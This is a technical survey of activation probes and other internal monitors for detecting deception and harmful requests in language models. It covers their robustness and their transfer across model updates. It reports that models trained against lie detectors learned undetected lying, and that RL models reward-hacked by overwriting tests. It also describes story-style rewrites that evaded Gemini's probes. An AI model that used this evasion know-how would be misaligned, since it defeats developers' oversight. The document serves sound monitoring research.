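Five positives and five negatives give 0.4σ². Adding thousands of negatives halves this to about 0.2σ², and after that only more positives reduce it. Ten positives would bring it to about 0.1σ².

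Tyagi and Heimersheim found that adding positive examples written by a language model could help a probe about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but that adding too many made it worse. The generated examples repeat the peculiarities of the originals, so a probe may rely more on those peculiarities as more examples are added. Probes on larger models needed fewer positive examples, which is useful because deception by larger models would matter most.

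### When the model suspects a test

Even a good test set may give a poor estimate of how a probe will work in deployment, because the model may recognise the test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK's system prompts in real use. The larger and newer models generally found most of them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Asking whether a prompt would appear in real use encourages suspicion, so the answers don't prove that the models had recognised the test while they were lying.

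Needham and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence for this, showing that language models often detect when they are being evaluated.

If the deceptive scenarios in a test look more artificial than the honest ones, a probe can score well by detecting artificiality, and it will then miss lies in ordinary work. A model that suspects it is being tested can also distort the results by behaving honestly, which leaves few lies to detect, or by treating the scenario as fiction, which turns its lies into role-play. Comparing honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt removes the difference in artificiality, but it doesn't show how the probe would score a lie by a model that believed the situation was real.

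## How monitors hold up when something is optimised against them

Nearly all the results so far come from fixed sets of texts that nobody chose to evade the monitor. In use, a monitor can face three kinds of pressure. A user may keep rewording a harmful request until one version passes. A developer may include the monitor's score in the model's training, which then rewards anything that lowers the score. Training for another purpose may also shift the activations accidentally.

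An accidental change to the model can break a monitor, but it isn't aimed at the monitor's mistakes, so retesting on the changed model gives a fair estimate of the damage. Optimisation against the monitor, whether by users or through training, favours the cases it gets wrong. A user can change only the text, while training can also change the activations the model computes for the same text.

### Why a fixed test set says little

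Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of the harmful requests in a test set. The first misses a random tenth of them, and the second misses the tenth written in one particular style. If every harmful request came to use that style, the first monitor would still catch 90% of them and the second would catch none.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Reinforcement learning has a model try many answers and reinforces the ones that earn a high reward. They trained Qwen3 4B on coding problems with a loophole that allowed reward hacking: the model could overwrite the tests and pass without solving anything. They reduced the reward when a monitor raised an alarm.

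The two real monitors were a max-pooled attention probe and a larger language model that judged the text. The artificial monitors gave the correct labels with a random share flipped. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as the real monitors or better, although the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. Most runs against the real monitors still ended in hacking.

If a monitor's mistakes are random, the model can't learn which hacks it will miss. Wong and colleagues estimate that hacking earned an average of 0.8 points against the 90% monitor, while trying to solve the problem earned about 1.25. But a hack that a real monitor always misses earns the full 3 points for passing the tests.

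### Adaptive red-teaming of the Gemini probes

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) defines an adaptive attack as one in which the attacker consults the monitor, or a stand-in for it, while choosing which prompts to keep. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks on Gemini.

In their test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short cyberattack request as a story. A rewrite counted only if the answer it produced was at least as harmful as the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. Otherwise, a rewrite that had lost its harmful content would have looked like a successful attack. The table compares these rewrites with a fixed list of published jailbreaks:

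| Classifier | Published jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling-mean attention probe | 2.4% | 42% |
| Plain attention probe | 2.4% | 43% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 11% | 28% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 3.0% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.7% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a detection prompt | 11% | 34% |

The rolling-mean probe missed far fewer of the published jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but twice as many of the rewritten ones. The linear probe's miss rate was only 14%, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

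The probes were not trained on any jailbreaks, and training on some might close part of the gap. But the attacker was fairly weak. An earlier version gave it up to ten turns, with feedback on whether each attempt had passed the monitor, and this worked no better than the same number of independent first attempts. Kramár and colleagues therefore dropped the feedback, so the rewritten attacks are only loosely adaptive. They also used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised its success rate per attempt from 20% to 26%. An attacker that made better use of feedback would probably succeed more often.

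Repeating a request raises the chance of success even without feedback. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89%.

The automated search also exploited a flaw in its scoring, which counted a missing response as a success. In early runs, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server. Kramár and colleagues changed the scoring to count missing responses as failures.

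### When training with a lie detector produces honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, simulated a developer who uses a lie detector to help choose which answers a model learns from. Their detector, a linear probe on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, screened the paired true and false answers in DolusChat. A careful reviewer checked every answer that the detector flagged, and a cheaper reviewer, who preferred the lie, handled the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

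If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever t is above a third. A detector that catches half of all lies should therefore be good enough, unless the model can learn which lies the detector misses.

Some models trained against a lie detector learned to evade it. When Cundy and Gleave used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, over 85% of the model's answers were deceptive. One model, trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies, lied 93% of the time, and nearly all of its lies scored below the alarm threshold. Many of these lies still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, but with more false alarms.

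Three things favoured honesty:

- **A high detection rate.** Models became mostly honest when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies.
- **Less exploration.** DPO, which learns from answers written in advance, kept the share of lies below 25% at realistic detection rates. GRPO has the model write eight answers to each prompt and scores them all, so it gives direct feedback on which lies pass.
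- **A strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought GRPO's lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies about 90% of the time.

This detector caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at 1%. At a threshold that suits live traffic, its detection rate would therefore fall in the range where GRPO produced models that lied. A developer who uses one probe for both live monitoring and training should probably set a lower threshold for training.

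These figures come from one dataset, in which every lie contradicts something earlier in the conversation, and the exact thresholds will differ elsewhere. The required detection rate may also rise as models become more capable. When Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a better model of the rewards, it needed a more sensitive detector to produce honesty.

### Frozen probes, refitted probes and frozen models

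Cundy and Gleave's detector always read the original model's activations, so the trained models could get past it only by changing what they wrote. A probe that reads the model being trained can also be evaded if training changes the activations for the same text.

Wong and colleagues measured drift by scoring each answer with the probe twice, once on the trained model's activations and once on the original model's. Drift is the first score minus the second, so an answer that scores 0.6 on the trained model's activations and 0.9 on the original's has a drift of −0.3. In their runs, the model first turned to hacks that the probe already missed, and its activations drifted later. The average drift was −0.24.

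They then trained a probe on examples of hacking from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, they saw no hacking or drift. In seven runs with different random seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32. The probe was becoming less reliable while the model's behaviour looked fine, so a developer needs to measure drift as well as behaviour.

One remedy is to keep refitting the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models that readily answered harmful requests, using probe scores as the training signal. When the probe was frozen, its loss fell to zero but the model stayed harmful. When they updated the probe after every training step, using the same labelled texts, harmfulness fell substantially. The same method raised Qwen3 14B's honesty score on MASK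 from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe.

The less harmful answers weren't always sensible. The models almost never refused outright, and often produced broken text or reinterpreted the request instead. When asked about making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The honesty training didn't have this side effect.

Libon and colleagues also trained new probes on the finished models. These had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. An auditor with labelled examples could therefore still train a new monitor, though the old one might not work.

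Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe three ways in which a probe can stop detecting a concept. The concept can move to another direction, where a refitted linear probe will find it. It can disappear from the layer, so no monitor there can read it. Or it can remain in a form that only a nonlinear monitor can read. For example, suppose two activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) on harmful texts and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) on harmless ones, with each pair equally common. Both classes average (0, 0), so a linear probe can't separate them, but the product of the two numbers is 1 on harmful texts and −1 on harmless ones. These changes can arise without any intention to hide the concept, because training favours whatever lowers the loss. In most of the settings Fel and colleagues tested, refitted linear probes recovered the concept.

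Another remedy is to freeze the whole model that the probe reads. The developer runs the trained model's answers through a frozen copy of the original model, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The model in training then can't improve its reward by shifting its own activations, as *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) points out for a similar design. Fel and colleagues tried this in Libon and colleagues' harmfulness setting. At the same level of usefulness, their models were less harmful than those trained with continuously updated probes, and monitors also worked better on them after training.

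Even if the probe reads a frozen copy, the model can still learn wording that the probe misses, which is how Cundy and Gleave's models got past their detector. It is also unclear how much ordinary reinforcement learning damages a probe that reads the changing model. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe stayed largely reliable as long as training did not pass gradients through its score, which would adjust the activations directly. Wong and colleagues passed no such gradients and still found substantial drift. Differences in model, task or length of training could explain the conflicting results.

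### Whether a sparse representation is harder to evade

The argument for a dictionary is that its latents may correspond to concepts the model has to represent. If a model needs the "weapon" latent to give useful advice about weapons, it can't switch that latent off and still give useful advice. A probe on the residual stream may rely on accidental cues that a model or user can change without making the advice worse.

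This only works if the model uses what the monitor reads. Silencing Vaddi and Vaddi's hallucination neurons barely changed the rate of wrong answers, which shows that the model may not. Dictionaries also have known systematic gaps that optimisation can exploit, such as a latent that does not activate on one whole class of weapons.

Findings on evasion give little support to any one representation. *Obfuscated Activations* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks could bypass SAE monitors, probes and anomaly detectors. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that evasion of one probe carried over to others of similar design, while max-pooled and attention probes resisted evasion. That resistance may be limited, because Wong and colleagues tested a probe that combined attention with max pooling, and most of the runs against it ended in hacking.

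Libon and colleagues' experiments come closest to a fair comparison of dense and sparse monitors. Some of their probes read the residual stream directly, while others first passed it through a sparse layer with the same form as an SAE's encoder. The models stayed harmful when either kind was frozen, but when the probes were updated, the sparse version with 16 probes reduced harmfulness more than a single linear probe did. The number of probes may explain this difference, since the best detector for honesty was a set of several linear probes. The sparse layer was also fitted to labelled examples, unlike a dictionary trained on ordinary text.

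Cundy and Gleave built a detector from a pretrained dictionary, using 1,598 latents whose descriptions mentioned lying or deceit. Its AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the residual probe. They reported no training against the dictionary detector, so the result doesn't directly show how well it resists evasion. But a less sensitive detector is a poor starting point, because a low detection rate led to lying.

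No study appears to compare neurons, the residual stream and a dictionary at equal attacker effort, so robustness is not yet a good reason to choose a dictionary. A convincing test would use one model, the same training examples, equally flexible classifiers and the same pooling. Researchers would set all three monitors to the same false positive rate, attack each separately with the same number of attempts or training steps, and count an attack only if the output was still harmful. The most useful result would be a curve of detection rate against effort, because a monitor that starts out less accurate could still decline more slowly.

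### Defences that work with any representation

Combining monitors helps if they make different mistakes, as Anthropic's probe and text classifier did on fixed attacks. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks independently will both miss only 1%, but if they tend to miss the same attacks, both may miss nearly 10%. Several probes of the same design on the same layer therefore give weaker protection than a probe combined with a separate model that reads the text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* uses an ensemble of probes during training, though, and optimises for the worst case among them so that a model gains less from satisfying just one.

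Redundancy also helps only if removing one direction leaves the others working. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that removing one direction was enough to disable refusal in four models, although earlier work had found several refusal-related features. They repeatedly found such a direction, blocked it and retrained the model to refuse without it. This cut the success of six kinds of jailbreak by 90% to 97%. The study concerns refusal, and the jailbreaks weren't designed for this defence, but it suggests that the many directions found for deception don't automatically make a monitor robust.

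A second-stage text classifier helps only with the attacks that the probe passes to it, and it can miss some of those too. When Wong and colleagues used their text judge in training, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. The presence of an explanation was only very weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so it accounts for little of the failure. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before answering helped one model and hurt another.

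Operators can also track alarms across a user's prompts instead of judging each prompt alone. If each rewritten attack independently has a 42% chance of passing, someone who sends five has about a 1% chance of triggering no alarm. This helps much less once an attacker has found wording that passes and can reuse it.

Adding successful attacks to the training data is another standard defence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as a loop of finding attacks and training on them, but warns that it is "not a silver bullet". Image classifiers have remained vulnerable after a decade of similar work.

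During training, a developer can also reduce the incentive to evade the monitor. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor, presumably because honest attempts succeeded more often. Heavier or more frequent penalties from the monitor could suppress hacking but also made evasion more likely.

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitors out of training. If the training monitor's score falls but a held-out monitor's score doesn't, the model has probably learned to evade the training monitor. The held-out monitor should differ in design, since evasion can carry over between similar probes.

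Using a held-out monitor to reject finished models optimises against it much less than using it as a reward does. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a deceptive model and the monitor catches 90% of those, with no false alarms. A model that passes then has a 2.4% chance of being deceptive (0.02/0.82). Rejecting models and starting again doesn't raise that figure, provided the runs are independent. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training method until models pass, the adjustments can select for models that the monitor misses.

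## Whether a monitor survives fine-tuning and model replacement

Developers often fine-tune, compress, or replace their models. Any of these changes can break a monitor, even if nobody is trying to evade it. How much work an update causes depends on what changed inside the model and on what the monitor reads.

### What can change and how much to redo

Updating a model can rotate the direction that represents a concept, so that a residual-stream probe's weights no longer align with it. It can also shift or stretch all the probe's scores, which preserves their order but makes the old threshold wrong. The main danger for a neuron monitor is that training changes a neuron's input weights and therefore what it responds to. A dictionary's encoder learned to represent the old model's activations and may fit the new model's poorly.

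A builder can reuse a monitor at four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the monitor unchanged | Nothing, apart from a test | Nothing |
| Reset the threshold | Harmless texts run through the new model | Scores that have shifted or stretched |
| Refit the monitor | Labelled texts run through the new model | A turned direction, or neurons and latents that respond to different things |
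| Retrain the dictionary, then refit | Millions of tokens of unlabelled text, then labelled texts | A dictionary that no longer fits |

Refitting changes the scores, so it also requires a new threshold. Retraining a dictionary from scratch usually means choosing latents again as well.

### How a direction can turn and still separate the classes

Suppose a probe reads only the first of two coordinates and raises an alarm above 2. Harmless texts have first coordinates between −1 and 1, and harmful texts between 3 and 5. The second coordinate is 4 for every text. An update then turns all the activations 30 degrees anticlockwise, so the probe now reads

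x₁ cos 30° − x₂ sin 30° ≈ 0.87x₁ − 2

Harmless texts now score between −2.87 and −1.13, and harmful ones between 0.60 and 2.33. The AUROC is still 1, because a threshold of 0 would separate the classes. But with the old threshold of 2, the monitor catches only about a fifth of the harmful texts, if their scores are evenly spread. A clockwise turn would raise the scores instead, and the monitor would flag half of the harmless texts.

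The turn doesn't reduce the AUROC here because the second coordinate never varies. If it did vary, the turn would mix some of that variation into the score as noise. Let σ₁ be the spread within each class along the original direction and σ₂ the spread at right angles to it. Measuring separation as the distance between the class means divided by the spread of the scores, a turn of θ leaves the old probe with this share of the separation:

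cos θ · σ₁ / √(σ₁² cos² θ + σ₂² sin² θ)

At 30 degrees, this is 100% if σ₂ is zero, 87% if the spreads are equal and 50% if σ₂ is three times σ₁. With Gaussian noise, an AUROC of 0.90 would stay at 0.90 in the first case and fall to 0.87 in the second and 0.74 in the third. So the angle alone isn't enough to predict whether a probe will keep working.

### From base models to reasoning and chat models

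Marios Tsatsos, an independent researcher, tested this on real models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes on four base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning model by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its larger model R1.

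The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts with matching vocabulary, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos sorted them into eight groups that kept each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart. He trained the probes on seven groups, tested them on the eighth and repeated this for every group. He chose the layer using only the training groups. The probes were logistic regressions on residual-stream activations averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt.

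For the base model and each successor, he subtracted the mean activation on safe prompts from the mean on unsafe ones. He measured rotation as the angle between the base model's difference and each successor's. He first divided every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model so that a few coordinates with extreme values would not dominate the angle.

| Base model | AUROC on base | On distilled model | On chat model | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, chat |
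|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 34.9° | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 35.1° | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 31.2° | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 30.5° | 17.1° |

The AUROC never fell much, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change. On OR-Bench, an independent set of prompts, the AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The safety direction wasn't unusual in turning this far under distillation. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and they turned by comparable amounts.

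The probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% they would have kept if the spreads were equal in all directions. Tsatsos points out that a probe registers movement only along its own weights, so part of the turn may have been at right angles to them. This would happen if training had already steered the weights away from noisy directions. The explanation is tentative, because it rests on four models and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

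A reused probe still scored lower than a new one trained on the successor, by 0.006 to 0.033 on XSTest and by up to 0.06 on OR-Bench, because the successors were usually easier to probe than the base models.

The old thresholds were less reliable than the rankings. At the default threshold, the false alarm rate on OR-Bench's prompts, which seem alarming but are harmless, was 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. As in the two-dimensional example, a probe can rank texts about as well as before and still raise many more false alarms.

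Tsatsos fed the chat models raw text without their usual chat format, so the results may not carry over exactly to a deployed chatbot. He also looked at models trained only by reinforcement learning, but their activations were almost identical to the base models', so he couldn't use them to test whether a probe still works after a substantial change.

### Why smaller updates broke other probes

Duan (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Duan trained linear probes on the residual streams of two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then kept the probes fixed while updating the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, did so in 43% of cases, and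 LoRA on top of a quantised model did so in 54%.

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal data had a drop this large, compared with 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for XSTest. Tsatsos may therefore have trained his probes on an unusually stable task.

Small changes in AUROC also hid larger losses where a monitor has to operate. For harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. Since this comparison holds the false positive rate fixed, resetting the threshold wouldn't recover the loss. (The test had only about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate means one or two false alarms and the figure is rough.)

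Light fine-tuning surprisingly did more damage than distillation on 800,000 samples, and the cause is unclear. The choice of task can't be the whole reason, because Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that standard probes on XSTest lost 0.05 to 0.10 of AUROC after Qwen models were fine-tuned to refuse. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain it either, since the worst loss Tsatsos found at any layer, with a simpler probe, was 0.03. Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, but this doesn't seem to be the cause, because in a small check, probes that read the response lost more AUROC (0.082, against 0.030 on the prompt). The prompt format might matter, since Duan used the chat format and Tsatsos used raw text, but neither study compared the two.

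The information itself nearly always survived. When Duan retrained a sample of probes on the updated models, the median probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC.

Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix M that maps new activations back to old ones. If x_old ≈ M x_new, then

w·x_old ≈ w·(M x_new) = (Mᵀw)·x_new

so the repair amounts to giving the probe new weights, Mᵀw. It fixed all 111 of the probes that needed fixing, out of 216. Duan counted a probe as fixed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is a low bar, but the personal-data probes recovered almost completely. The method is a useful step between resetting a threshold and refitting, provided that the builder still has the old model or its stored activations.

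### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

A successor trained from the same base model shares the old model's coordinates at least roughly, but an unrelated model doesn't, even if its residual stream has the same width. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have equal width and depth, and the probes performed at chance.

They therefore described each text by how similar it is to a fixed list of example texts, called anchors. For a text x, they join the residual vectors from all layers into one long vector g(x), do the same for each anchor a₁ to a_k, and compute

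R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k))]

The probe reads these k angles instead of the activations. The experiments used 300 or 600 anchors, depending on the task. Models of any size produce the same number of angles, and each angle always refers to the same anchor. Rotating all the activations together leaves the angles unchanged, as does multiplying them all by the same positive number. In the two-dimensional example, a monitor built this way would even keep its old threshold. Adding the same vector to every activation would change the angles, though, so the method doesn't protect against every shift.

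To use an old probe on a new model, the builder only has to run the anchors through that model and needs no labels. The table gives AUROCs averaged over several models. For the last column, Bakker and Louizos chose the probe that worked best on other models for which they had labels, then applied it to a new model.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, new model |
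|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe exchange, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe exchange, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct maths solution, early in the answer | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (two choices) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Correct option, MMLU (two choices) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |

Describing texts by anchors lowers a probe's performance only slightly on the original model, and improves it on some tasks. Moving the probe to a new model loses almost nothing on MMLU's general-knowledge questions but much more on safety, where the two probes kept about 81% and 90% of their advantage over guessing.

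Results were worse for some model families that played no part in choosing the probes. On Toxic-chat, the AUROC was 0.876 for OLMo 3 7B but 0.669 for GPT-OSS 20B. The maths probe scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so the information was present in a form the old probe couldn't use. Losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos measured detection at a 10% false positive rate, which is far too high for most live traffic. An anchored probe looks more useful as a stopgap than as a permanent monitor, giving the builder time to collect labels for the new model.

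The anchored probes also held up better when the same model received refusal training, losing at most 0.042 of AUROC, but this may be because they combined six layers while the ordinary probes read one. Anchored probes on a single layer did worse than ordinary ones on the 7B model. The anchors' activations in this test also came from the model before its update, so anchoring didn't cancel out a rotation of the new activations, and recomputing the anchors gave no consistent improvement. An ordinary probe on all six layers would be the right control.

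Another option is to fit a map between the two models' residual streams, much as in Duan's repair. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used such maps to move a dictionary's weights from a small model to a larger one. Starting from the moved dictionary could halve the compute needed to train one for the larger model.

### Dictionaries after chat, safety and reasoning training

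Dictionaries take a lot of compute to train, so people have wanted to reuse them since the early work on SAEs. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced a layer's activations in the chat version of Mistral 7B with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a scale where 100% means no damage, a dictionary trained on the base model scored 98.85% and one trained on the chat model scored 99.01%. The gap in explained variance was wider, with 60.9% for the base model's dictionary and 69.2% for the chat model's.

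The base dictionary did not transfer for Gemma 1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training. In all the models, it also failed on extremely large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. For Mistral, training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens from the chat model fixed this and matched a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

A dictionary can reconstruct the new model's activations well even if its latents respond to different texts, and a monitor depends on which texts they respond to. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found this in Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Reconstruction was only 7% to 8% worse for the chat model on conversations than for the base model on web text, and most of that difference came from the change of text. But on the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations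 differed most, only a tenth to a half of the latents active in either model were active in both.

They also picked the 64 latents in Gemma 2 2B that responded most strongly to harmful instructions relative to harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five latents were on both lists. A builder who had chosen latents on the base model would thus have missed nearly all the latents that best signalled harm in the chat model. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because the two models received different formats and the researchers read a different token in each. They didn't measure how accurately the latents chosen on the base model would have detected harm in the chat model.

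A latent's built-in threshold makes this kind of drift harder to repair. In the two-dimensional example, a latent that computes max(0, x₁ − 2) outputs between 1 and 3 on harmful texts before the turn. Afterwards it outputs 0 on about four-fifths of them, as it does on harmless texts. Resetting the alarm's threshold can't recover those texts, although changing the latent's offset would. A linear residual probe avoids the problem because it keeps the full range of scores.

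Reasoning training may affect fewer latents. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on mathematical reasoning produced its largest shifts in a small subset of latents. A harm monitor benefits from this only if it reads none of those latents. A builder can check by recording how strongly and how often each chosen latent is active on a fixed set of texts before and after an update, as *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does. This check could miss a latent that is active just as often but on the wrong texts, so the builder also needs some labeled texts.

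### Neurons between chat and base models

Neurons probably survive fine-tuning fairly well because the rest of the model relies on them. Training has to keep a neuron compatible with the components that read its output, or change those components too. An external dictionary is not part of the model, so training does not keep it up to date. Reading neurons does not help a monitor transfer to an unrelated model, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, and neuron 500 in one model has no counterpart at that position in another.

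The best evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who applied their hallucination classifiers for six chat models unchanged to the corresponding base models. They measured performance with AUROC, which needs no threshold, because chat training changes the typical size of activations and makes the old thresholds unreliable. All the classifiers beat guessing on all three sets of questions, and those for the two Mistral models exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA. In most of the models, chat training also changed the weights of the selected neurons less than those of a typical neuron.

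This shows that the neurons carried a useful signal before chat training, but the test ran in the opposite direction to a normal update. The researchers reported accuracy rather than AUROC for the chat models, so it is unclear how much performance dropped in the move. Hallucination may also be a favourable case, because safety training deliberately changes how a model handles harmful requests, so neurons that detect harm could change more.

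### What to redo after each update

| Update | Residual probe | Neuron monitor | Dictionary monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Spot-check, usually keep | No direct test | No direct test of a monitor |
| Fine-tuning, or a successor from the same base | Test, reset the threshold, then realign or refit if needed | Test and reset the threshold, refit if the ranking has worsened | Test the chosen latents, choose again if needed, update the dictionary if it fits badly |
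| Unrelated model | Refit, or move an anchored probe | Rank all the neurons again and refit | Train or move a dictionary, choose latents and refit |

A residual probe takes the least work to repair, because refitting it requires only labelled texts and a small regression. A neuron monitor needs similar data, plus a new search for neurons if the old ones no longer work. A dictionary monitor also depends on its dictionary, which can go out of date.

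No study appears to have frozen all three monitors on one model, applied the same update and compared how much performance each lost on the same texts. The existing results can't replace that test because each study measured something different. Duan and Tsatsos measured harm detection with residual probes, Gao and colleagues measured hallucination with neurons, and Galichin and colleagues measured which latents were active rather than how well a monitor worked.

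## What each kind of monitor costs

A monitor adds computation to every token, requires memory and data movement, and needs training once and upkeep whenever the model changes. Neuron and residual-stream monitors add almost no computation per token. A dictionary monitor can add nearly as little, but it can also add more than half the computation of a forward pass (one run of a token through the model), depending on how much of the dictionary it computes.

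### Operations per token

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. If a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, or about 16 billion per token for Llama's 8 billion weights. A weighted sum of n numbers takes 2n operations.

| What the monitor reads | Operations per token | Share of the forward pass |
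|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons | 20 | Negligible |
| 1,000 neurons | 2,000 | 0.00001% |
| Residual stream, one layer | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| Residual stream, all 32 layers | 262,144 | 0.0016% |
| 1,000 latents from one dictionary | 8.2 million | 0.05% |
| All 32,768 latents of one dictionary | 268 million | 1.7% |
| All 131,072 latents of a larger dictionary | 1.07 billion | 6.7% |
| 32,768 latents at each of the 32 layers | 8.6 billion | 54% |

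Neurons require the least extra computation because the model has already computed their activations. The monitor has to compute a latent itself, because latents aren't part of the model. Each one is a weighted sum of 4,096 residual coordinates, so it takes as much computation as a whole one-layer residual probe.

The figure for 1,000 latents applies if each latent has a fixed threshold, as in JumpReLU, since TopK would require computing all 32,768. Some monitors need far fewer latents. With plenty of training data, Tillman and Mossing got competitive results on harassment from 10. On Llama, 10 latents would take about 82,000 operations, fewer than an all-layer residual probe.

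Some design choices add computation that is easy to overlook. A dictionary that reads a layer's neurons instead of the residual stream has 3.5 times as many inputs, so each latent takes 3.5 times as much computation. The contribution measure from the hallucination studies divides by the length of the MLP's output, which takes about 8,192 operations in every layer the monitor reads. For nine neurons in nine different layers, that is about 74,000 operations, compared with 18 for the weighted sum.

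The shares in the table are for fairly short texts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that attention in this model adds 262,144·S operations per token for a text of S tokens. At about 61,000 tokens, this doubles the computation in the forward pass, which halves a monitor's share of the total.

### Memory and data movement

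A full encoder for one layer, with 32,768 latents, has 134 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 268 MB, compared with about 16 GB for Llama itself. Encoders for all 32 layers would need 8.6 GB. The weights for 1,000 latents take up only 8 MB, and an all-layer residual probe needs about 0.3 MB. When a model writes one token at a time for a few users, its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read weights from memory, so a full encoder for one layer would add roughly 1.7% to the time per token.

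Moving the activations can take longer than the arithmetic. At 32 bits per number, one token's residual vector takes 16 KB at one layer and 524 KB across all layers, while all its neurons take 1.8 MB. For a 1,000-token prompt, copying the residual vectors at every layer from the graphics processor (GPU) to the main processor moves 524 MB. If the GPU computes the scores, it sends only 4 KB.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that an all-layer linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B took 0.35 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 100 milliseconds for processing a typical prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had about five times as many inputs but took only twice as long, so much of the delay is probably fixed overhead. The probe runs once, at the end of the prompt. If a 0.35-millisecond delay applied to every generated token, and each token took 5 to 50 milliseconds to generate, it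 would add between 0.7% and 7% to generation time.

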